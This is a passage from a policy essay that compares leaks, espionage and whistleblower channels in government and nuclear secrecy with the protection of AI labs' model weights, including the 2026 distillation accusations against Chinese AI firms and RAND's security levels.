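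Agencies also miss leaks or choose not to report them. In the late 1990s, classified information appeared every few days in the articles of a single *Washington Times* reporter, Bill Gertz, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That suggests roughly 100 leaks a year to one journalist, while Attorney General Janet Reno testified in 2000 that agencies were reporting about 50 a year in total. The true rate could therefore be several times the official one. This table shows how the 2019 figure changes under different assumptions:

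| Share of leaks that agencies report | Leaks in 2019 | Leaks per 100,000 people with access | People with access per leak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 71 | 2.4 | 41,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 710 | 24 | 4,150 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,100 | 241 | 415 |

The last row would mean about 19 leaks a day, which is plausible only if the count includes every classified detail an official mentions to a reporter. Even then, more than 99 percent of people with access would leak nothing in a given year.

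Prosecutions are too rare to show how common leaks are. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department charged eight people with leaking to the press, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). Agencies reported 334 suspected leaks from 2017 through 2020, or about 42 for every defendant. Charges were even rarer before that. Between September 2001 and February 2008, the FBI opened and closed 85 leak investigations, none of which led to a prosecution. *Bringing the Reporters Committee’s list of unauthorized media disclosures to life* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press) counts four cases over classified leaks to the media before 2009 and 18 in the following ten years. Reported leaks did not rise nearly as steeply, so most of the increase probably came from prosecutors becoming more willing to bring cases and better able to trace sources.

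### Four large disclosures

A leak rate counts every disclosure equally. In February 2010, the State Department reported a leak four days after WikiLeaks published one diplomatic cable. Chelsea Manning, the source of that cable, had access to about 250,000 others.

| Source | Access | How the material left | Time to detection | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, 1971 | Analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that held the Pentagon Papers | Photocopied about 7,000 pages with Anthony Russo, a former colleague | About 20 months from first copying to publication; a journalist named him within days | Successive administrations had misled the public about the Vietnam War |
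| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Copied files from a military network and sent them to WikiLeaks | Nearly four months from first upload to arrest | Military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, diplomatic cables, and a video of a helicopter attack that killed civilians |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | NSA contractor in Hawaii who administered computer systems | Carried digital copies to Hong Kong and gave them to journalists | Months of copying; he named himself within days of the first story | The NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk |
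| Jack Teixeira, 2023 | Air National Guard computer specialist in Massachusetts | Typed out and later photographed documents, then posted them in online chat groups | More than a year from first posts to arrest | US assessments of Ukraine's military weaknesses, and evidence of spying on allies |

Digital copying made leaks larger and less selective. Ellsberg needed months to copy the Pentagon Papers, and he held back four volumes on peace negotiations. Manning could copy hundreds of thousands of files but could not have read them all.

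Three of the four could open far more files than their work required. After the September 11 attacks, agencies pooled information so that analysts could connect facts from different sources, which is why a soldier near Baghdad could read diplomatic cables from Iceland. Snowden and Teixeira had broad access because they maintained the computers. The need-to-know rule applied to all of them on paper, but the networks did not enforce it.

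Automatic monitoring caught none of the four. A hacker Manning had confided in online alerted the authorities. Teixeira's supervisors had admonished him twice in 2022 for his interest in intelligence unrelated to his job, but he kept his access.

Monitoring has since become more useful for finding a source after publication. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, for allegedly leaking classified reports to a journalist who published a newsletter. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), investigators compared database logs with records of who had opened the newsletter from the government facility. At most six people had visited the newsletter's page, and Brinksman was the only one they identified who had opened all five classified reports and all five related articles. Prosecutors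 have not yet proved the charge, and they say the suspicious access had gone on for about seven months.

### Why nuclear weapon designs rarely leak

Nuclear weapon designs leak to the public much less often than secrets about intelligence or policy. None of the four disclosures gave the public a usable bomb design, and no American is known to have gone to prison for giving such a design to the press.

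The small number of people with access explains much of this. If 5,000 people knew important details of American warheads, then at the official leak rate for 2019 they would leak about once every eight years. If agencies report only a tenth of leaks, the same group would leak more than once a year, which would be hard to overlook. So either nuclear workers leak less than other people with clearances, or the general rate is close to the official one.

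Harsher punishment is a weaker explanation, because revealing Restricted Data without intending harm carries the same maximum sentence as revealing other defense secrets.

Motive probably matters more. Officials leak to expose wrongdoing, win a policy dispute or impress somebody, and a warhead blueprint helps little with any of these. Ellsberg is a good test because he had also worked on plans for nuclear war. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that he had copied thousands of pages of nuclear documents and meant to release them after the Pentagon Papers, but his brother buried them at a dump for safekeeping and a storm scattered them. He wanted the public to see papers about war planning and the risk of catastrophe, not instructions for building a bomb.

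Some design leaks may also go unnoticed, because the government usually answers "no comment" and readers can't tell a leaked fact from a good guess. The record of public leaks covers only one kind of failure, since spies gave the Soviet Union bomb designs that newspapers knew nothing about.

### Leaks from technology companies

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before leaving in May 2021. Much of the material was on an internal network that employees across the company could read. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on the documents that September, and Haugen revealed her identity in early October. The public learned that Facebook's own researchers had found Instagram worsened body image problems for some teenage girls, and that the company had exempted many prominent users from its normal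 rules. Facebook then closed some internal groups on safety to employees who did not work on the subject. This resembled a need-to-know rule and probably made it harder for employees to notice problems outside their own teams.

Leaking a model's weights has a different effect because it gives the public the technology itself. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta asked some websites to remove copies but could not recall the files. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Both companies had already sent the weights to outsiders, so these cases provide little evidence of how well a lab protects weights that never leave its own computers.

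Internal messages leak more easily. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent staff a memo attacking OpenAI over its new contract with the Pentagon, and it had reached the press by March 4. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reported that Amodei had apparently sent it to all employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In the memo, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater." Much of the memo was embarrassing rather than commercially valuable, so it might not have qualified as a trade secret.

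AI companies have fired people for leaking. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. In February 2025 Meta said it had fired roughly 20 employees for leaking confidential information and expected to fire more.

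Meta had about 74,000 employees, so those dismissals amount to 27 per 100,000, about 11 times the government's official leak rate. But the two figures measure different things. Meta counted leakers it had identified, perhaps over more than a year, and could fire them for repeating what an executive had said at a staff meeting. The government figure covers suspected disclosures of classified information, whether or not anyone found the source. Agencies also discipline leakers without prosecuting them, but there is no public count of those cases.

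### Authorized leaks, accidents and lawsuits

Some apparent leaks come from people with the authority to release the information. A White House aide may describe a secret operation to a reporter because the president wants credit for it, and an executive may reveal a future product to attract investors. Readers see an anonymous source in both cases and cannot tell whether anyone broke a rule.

Official counts probably miss most of these disclosures. The Intercept cites a 2013 study by the law professor David Pozen, who wrote that political appointees in many agencies appear to substantially control which leaks the Justice Department hears about. Officials have little reason to report a disclosure that their own leaders arranged. Senior officials can still be charged years later, though. In October 2026 prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director and critic of President Trump, over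 an alleged leak to *The New York Times* ten years earlier, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). Comey's lawyers say he is innocent.

Other secrets become public by mistake. In March 2025 President Trump's national security adviser accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat in which the defense secretary gave the timing of air strikes on Yemen. The administration denied that the messages were classified, so a count of classified leaks might omit the episode.

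*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports two accidental exposures at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured content management system revealed information about the company's Mythos Preview model before its planned announcement. Later that month, Anthropic exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access, which was an intrusion rather than a leak. A rate per employee is a poor measure of accidental exposures, because one wrong setting can expose a file to everyone on the internet, however few employees were allowed to open it.

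Lawsuits release corporate secrets lawfully. Each side can demand the other's internal documents, and a judge needs a good reason to keep important evidence sealed. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public a 2025 deposition of Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist. The deposition described a 52-page memo in which Sutskever had accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. The government has more protection in court. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in a criminal case can let prosecutors substitute an unclassified summary for a secret document. If the judge insists on disclosure, prosecutors can drop a charge instead.

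### Comparing agencies with AI labs

Even at ten times the government's official rate, an AI lab with 5,000 employees would have little more than one leak a year, the same as the group of 5,000 nuclear workers. Reporters obtain internal messages from the large labs more often than that, but this difference alone may not show that classification prevents leaks far better than trade secrecy does.

The comparison is unfair because an agency would not classify most of those messages. A cabinet secretary's angry email about a rival department is usually unclassified, so its leak would not belong in the Justice Department's count. A fairer comparison would include only a lab's most valuable secrets, such as its weights and the details of its training methods. The labs look much better on weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2023 to the spring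 of 2026, and none of them put a model's weights online. Leaks of training methods are harder to count because a researcher can describe a method to a friend at another lab without leaving a record.

The evidence is better on how access affects the size of a leak. Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and Haugen all used systems that let them read material far outside their own work, and in each case the organization had accepted the risk of broad access to help staff share information or keep the computers running. AI labs face the same trade-off when they decide how many researchers may read about an experiment or copy a model.

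## How foreign states steal from weapons programs and from companies

Records of espionage are even less complete than records of leaks, because spies try to hide their thefts, unlike leakers, who want the public to see the secret. The Soviet theft of atomic bomb secrets is unusually well documented, because the US government has released Soviet cables that it decrypted and historians have obtained notes from the files of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

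### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

Historians have identified four Soviet spies who worked at Los Alamos during the war.

| Spy | Position | Information passed on | How investigators found him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist with the British team | Design of the plutonium bomb; data on separating uranium isotopes | Decrypted Soviet cables | Confessed in 1950; served nine years in a British prison |
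| Theodore Hall | Physicist | Design of the plutonium bomb; methods of separating uranium | Decrypted Soviet cables | Never charged |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Sketches of bomb parts and a piece of the triggering mechanism | A courier named him | Served nine and a half years |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | Uncertain; he worked on the bomb's firing circuit | An FBI informant, in 1955 | Had already moved to the Soviet Union |

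Clearances failed partly because the Manhattan Project needed scarce talent. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis, and Groves accepted British assurances about him. Hall joined at 18 and offered his services to the Soviets at 19. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that many of the world's best scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union, so stricter screening would have excluded some of the project's most capable people. It estimates that fewer than one employee in a thousand spied, but those who did delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material.

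Dividing the work into compartments limited what the junior spies could take. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) describes Seborer as having only a narrow view of the project. But Fuchs had helped develop the plutonium bomb and knew as much about it as anyone. A need-to-know rule offers little protection against a spy who needs to know most of the secret to do his job.

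Groves later told Congress that the Manhattan Project's security officers had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. The FBI and Army intelligence, which shared responsibility for catching spies, distrusted each other. Officials did not realize how badly they had failed. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 1944 internal history that credited investigators with preventing the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information."

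American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 by matching details in Soviet cables to his career. A British interrogator told Fuchs that the authorities were certain of his guilt, without revealing how they knew, and Fuchs eventually confessed. In May 1950 he identified a photograph of his courier, Harry Gold, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, whose arrest led agents to his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. Prosecutors could not charge him without revealing that the United States was reading Soviet cables, so he went free, and the public learned about him only in 1995. Seborer's name became public only in 2019.

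### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949. The historian David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is a standard account of the Soviet program, estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. That implies espionage sped up the program by two to three years.

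Forecasts that American experts made before they knew about the spies give another estimate of the time saved. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast by physicists that the Soviets would need about five years, which put their first bomb in 1951, two years after the actual test. That gap fits Holloway's estimate, but forecasts varied widely. The physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that the Soviet bomb was at least four years away and might not arrive before 1970.

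Historians disagree about how useful the stolen material was. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, John Earl Haynes says that it let the Soviets avoid American dead ends and finish in a fraction of the time and cost. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything in case it was disinformation. But he accepts that it gave them confidence, and receiving the same design from both Fuchs and Hall must have helped.

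Holloway's estimate seems reasonable, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. The spies' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project that the US government published in August 1945. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide and filled some of its deliberate gaps with stolen documents.

### The W88 and Wen Ho Lee

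China's alleged theft of American warhead designs is much less certain. In 1995 a Chinese man gave American intelligence a Chinese document dated 1988 that contained secret details of the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, for reasons that remain unclear.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. The Cox Report concluded that the stolen information had helped make Chinese weapon designs comparable to American ones.

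American intelligence agencies had reached a more cautious judgment a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its work. But they did not know whether China had any blueprints, and thought it more likely that Chinese designers had used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. China had also learned from publications, conferences and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. Scholars at Stanford, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, criticized the Cox Report for factual errors and inflammatory language.

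The search for the source of the W88 details went badly wrong. Investigators focused early on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born computer scientist at Los Alamos, although hundreds of people in government agencies and defense companies had received documents with similar information. Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999. The FBI then discovered that he had copied files used to simulate nuclear explosions to an unsecured network and to portable tapes. Investigators never found several of the tapes.

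Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling these files, none of which accused him of giving China the W88 design. Lee spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge, James Parker, released him and apologized for the government's conduct. Lee had broken serious security rules, but no public evidence connects him to the W88 document, whose source is still unknown.

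### How states reach company secrets

Foreign states steal from companies in several ways, which they often combine. Some insiders approach a foreign government or its companies on their own initiative, as Ding did after copying Google's files. Intelligence officers recruit others. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, and later asked the engineer for technical information about jet engines. GE and the FBI used the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. In 2022 an American judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

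A company can also get a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chipmaker, hired employees from the American company Micron who brought confidential files on memory chips. United Microelectronics was developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company with state backing. It pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but in 2024 a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage. As in Ding's case, prosecutors could prove the theft more easily than they could connect it to a foreign state.

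In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but they never stood trial. One of the officers allegedly stole Westinghouse's designs for the pipes in a nuclear power plant. The company was building four such plants in China.

Foreign spies may find it easier to reach a target through a weakly protected supplier. In 2018 American prosecutors accused two Chinese hackers of breaking into companies that manage computer networks for other businesses and using that access to enter the customers' systems. China denied involvement.

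The United States spies on foreign companies too. Documents that Snowden copied showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. American officials say they do this for national security and do not pass stolen trade secrets to American companies. China and several other countries have not always accepted that distinction.

### What case counts leave out

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, maintains a list of reported Chinese espionage against the United States. Its 2023 version contains 224 cases since 2000. Just over half involved attempts to obtain commercial technology, and fewer than a third involved military technology. Nearly half involved hacking.

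The list is a poor guide to how much espionage takes place. It includes only public cases and leaves out more than 1,200 civil suits over intellectual property, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and spying on American companies inside China. Because it covers only China, it cannot show whether China steals more than other countries.

Prosecution patterns add another bias. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative directed prosecutors' attention to Chinese cases, which would have raised the number of prosecutions even if thefts had not increased. Some accusations were also wrong. The legal scholar Andrew Kim found that about a fifth of the people of Asian heritage charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015 were never proven guilty of a serious crime, roughly twice the share among defendants with Western names.

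### Intrusions at AI labs

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to *The New York Times*, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders could not check that belief, and a count of public cases would have missed the theft until the *Times* reported it.

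*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor in April 2026, on the day the company launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model to a limited set of users. They are not known to have copied its weights, and without a copy they could no longer use the model once Anthropic cut off their access.

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only limited evidence that no theft had occurred, because a foreign state that had the weights would have every reason to use them secretly. The lab might also be unaware of the theft, just as Manhattan Project officials wrongly believed they had stopped the spies.

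### The distillation accusations

American accusations against Chinese AI companies mostly concern distillation, which requires access to a model's answers but not its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

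The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. This written reasoning could be used to train another model to reason, even though labs usually hide their models' full reasoning.

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own K3 model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six companies of distillation, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four that Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' approach to building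 AI. They said it had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness," but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted, they did not say that Beijing had ordered it.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had also not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on those made in June. In July, however, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because American companies distill Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies. After the September accusations, the Chinese government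 threatened countermeasures, according to the Associated Press (2026).

The ministry's argument about timing is weak. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The complaint about a double standard is stronger, since distillation is common across the industry. But using false accounts to get around a supplier's ban is different from training on a model whose owner allows it.

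The evidence that the campaigns took place is fairly strong. Anthropic said it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the underlying records, and it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

It is harder to judge how much distillation improved the Chinese models. The three agencies described the extraction of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so distilled text could be only a tiny fraction of the total. But developers can use a small amount of good material late in training to teach reasoning or coding, so distilled text is more valuable than its share of the total suggests. Distillation probably helped these companies close part of the gap, but they still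 had to build capable models of their own to train on the answers.

Labs have trouble stopping distillation because they sell the same answers to ordinary customers. The three agencies suggested that labs secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a lab wrongly suspected a customer, that customer would then get worse answers without knowing it.

### RAND's five security levels

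In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, defined five levels of security for a model's weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attack the lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attack the lab can probably stop | Approximate size of that attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
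| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

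The levels describe results rather than products, so a lab with excellent encryption would still fall short of SL4 if one administrator, acting alone, could copy the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the frontier labs are at roughly SL3 in 2026, with a few measures that approach SL4. If that is right, they can probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. The estimate relies largely on the labs' own disclosures, and a lab's real level could be lower. The essay recommends that labs first protect the models they use only internally, because these may be more capable than the public ones or lack their safeguards.

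### What a thief can do with stolen weights

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union needed four years after the war to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the plutonium design helped it get around Western controls on materials. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore. Extracting enough bomb-grade uranium from the poorer Soviet ore would have been slow, but that ore was good enough for making plutonium.

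Model weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a design. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, takes up about one terabyte and would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours and then train away its safeguards.

A state can afford the computers needed to run the model. An analyst quoted by Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* said that running a model as large as K3 well requires racks of Nvidia chips, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. One rack would be enough for a small team of hackers, while serving millions of customers would take many.

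| Stolen item | What the thief still needs | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Fissile material, factories and skilled engineers | Decades |
| Model weights | Computers to run the model | Probably a year or two, until better models are widely available |
| Training methods | Data, many more computers and experienced researchers | Until competitors discover them or better methods replace them |
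| Answers collected for distillation | A capable model to train, and computers to train it | Until the next generation of models |

Stealing a model's weights also doesn't give the thief the ability to build the next model. Much of that ability is experienced researchers' judgment about which experiments are worth trying, which a spy can't easily copy. A state that stole one model would catch up at once, then start to fall behind again unless it could steal the next one or use the first to speed up its own research.

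Secrecy has to protect model weights better than it protected the bomb, because a thief who has the weights doesn't need a slow industrial stage, which would give the victim time to respond. If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by only two or three years, since capable scientists were already working on it. Perfect secrecy would probably delay a capable AI competitor by less, because that competitor can learn from published research and from the models' answers.

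Even a short delay can be useful. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, and some historians think the Soviet bomb made him more willing to take the risk. A lab with a lead of several months could likewise use that time to fix software flaws its model had found, before an adversary had a model that could exploit them. To delay an adversary for longer, governments would have to control something besides information. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since a competitor needs them to run stolen weights and to train its own models.

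## Channels for reporting wrongdoing inside secret work

An employee who discovers wrongdoing in secret work can commit a crime or break a contract by telling the wrong person about it. But classification rules allow a person with a clearance to take classified information to supervisors, inspectors general and some members of Congress, and trade secret law allows a company's employee to take trade secrets to government officials or a lawyer.

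### From an inspector general to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created the main route for employees and contractors of US intelligence agencies to report wrongdoing to Congress. An analyst who learns that an agency has hidden a spy satellite's failure from Congress can tell a supervisor, but a complaint meant for Congress normally goes first to an inspector general, an official who audits an agency and investigates misconduct there.

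The inspector general decides whether the complaint is an "urgent concern." DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, lists what qualifies: a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress or deliberate withholding of facts from it, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. Disagreements about policy do not count. The complaint then follows these steps:

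1. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency.
2. The agency head has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the analyst may take it to the committees directly, but must first get the agency head's directions on protecting the classified information.

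The statute sets no deadline for those directions, so an agency head can delay a complaint, even one about their own conduct. Meanwhile, the analyst can tell the committees that the complaint exists and when it was filed.

In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and an "urgent concern," but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to Congress at first. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint did not meet the definition of an urgent concern because the president is not part of the intelligence community. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general reported the dispute, and the complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is an urgent concern.

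None of these channels lets an employee give classified information to a reporter, however serious the wrongdoing. The employee is also not allowed to share it with their own lawyer unless the lawyer has a clearance and the government gives permission.

### Protection against reprisal

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, despite its name, did not forbid agencies to punish whistleblowers. President Obama prohibited such reprisals in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which bars agencies from firing or demoting employees, or revoking their clearances, for reporting through approved channels. Congress put these protections into law in 2014. Contractors gained specific protection against reprisals only in January 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor, had earlier cited the lack of such protection to explain why he went to the press.

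An employee who loses a clearance can appeal within the agency and keep their employment status until the appeal ends. They can then ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to convene a three-member review panel, but the inspector general can decline, and the agency head can reject the panel's recommendation. DeVine notes that the 2014 law provides no right to sue over a clearance. An agency can also defend itself by showing that it would more likely than not have revoked the clearance anyway.

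### How well the intelligence route has worked

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community opened 318 complaints from October 2025 through March 2026, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). Of these, 101 came from private citizens. Only 17 came from the NSA and 14 from the CIA, though both agencies have their own inspectors general.

Seven people filed urgent concern complaints, and none reached Congress through the office in that period. The inspector general found that three did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. Two complainants were not eligible to use the process, one withdrew, and one case was still open. In one of the three rejected cases, new evidence arrived after the 14-day review had ended. The deadline prevents an inspector general from delaying a complaint but leaves little time to investigate it.

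The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community also closed six reprisal investigations and partly substantiated one of them, in which an employee said an agency had twice denied them promotion. The others may have been unfounded, but reprisals are also hard to prove because the agency holds most of the evidence. The office reported that it often has to request records from units that the people under investigation may lead. It closed three requests for external review panels and had 28 under evaluation. At that pace it would need more than four years to clear the backlog, although in February 2026 it moved the evaluations to its lawyers to speed them up.

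A complaint that began in April 2025 stalled for lack of security directions. An intelligence employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. According to Newsday, news outlets reported that the complaint accused Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, of blocking the NSA from sharing an intercepted call.

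Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers, describes the delay. On June 6, 2025, the inspector general's office told the employee that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that it could not judge their credibility. The employee asked for Gabbard's directions that day, and the office repeated the request at least monthly. On June 9, the office decided that the first allegation did not appear credible, but the employee did not learn this until February 2026.

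On February 2, 2026, the inspector general finally showed the complaint to the "Gang of Eight," the leaders of both parties in Congress and on its intelligence committees. They could not take notes. In a letter that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published three weeks later, the committees' senior Democrats said the complaint was heavily redacted and that Gabbard had still not given the employee directions. Her office had also refused to show them the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege.

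Gabbard said that her acting general counsel never told her about the request. Her office maintained that she acted lawfully throughout, according to Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). Christopher Fox, who became inspector general after the complaint arrived, wrote that he would probably not have considered it urgent. The allegations may have been weak, but the same delay could have stopped a strong complaint. The 1998 Act also bars courts from reviewing how officials handle complaints made under it.

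Critics also questioned the office's independence. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Greenblatt objected that Gabbard had placed an adviser there in May 2025 and that Fox had recently been a senior adviser himself. Gabbard's office replied that the adviser had found the existing staff politicized.

Inspectors general have become weaker across the government. Trump has fired nearly 20 of them (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). Cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024 (Katz and Alms, 2026, *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*). In August 2026, a watchdog found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements lacked provisions on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights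 provisions*). An employee who read only the agreement might not know that there was any lawful way to report wrongdoing.

### Nuclear contractors

Contractors run most Energy Department sites, including the weapons laboratories, but the main federal whistleblower law covers only government employees. The department therefore created a program for contractors' employees in 1992. It protects employees who tell the department, Congress or their employer about practices they believe are unsafe, illegal, fraudulent or wasteful. It also protects those who refuse to take part in illegal or dangerous work, according to *903.900 Scope of subpart*, a summary in the federal purchasing rules.

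The program does not protect improper disclosures of Restricted Data or other classified information, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. A physicist could report a warhead flaw to a cleared department official, but would lose protection by emailing the design details to a congressional aide who lacks a clearance.

Under a separate law on contractors, the Department of Energy's inspector general investigates a reprisal complaint and the Office of Hearings and Appeals then decides it. In the case *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026), the investigators reported in June and the office decided in September. Contractors' employees who report nuclear safety violations can also complain to the Labor Department under the Energy Reorganization Act, and may go to federal court if that department takes more than a year to decide. Intelligence employees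 who lose a clearance have no such outside judge.

### Reporting inside a private company

No single whistleblower law covers employees of American companies, so their protection depends on what they report and to whom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, or certain other frauds, to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers a reprisal has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint. To win, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, which is a harder test than an intelligence agency faces in a dispute over a security clearance.

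The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people whose original information helps the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) impose penalties of more than $1 million. They can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects. The act also forbids retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

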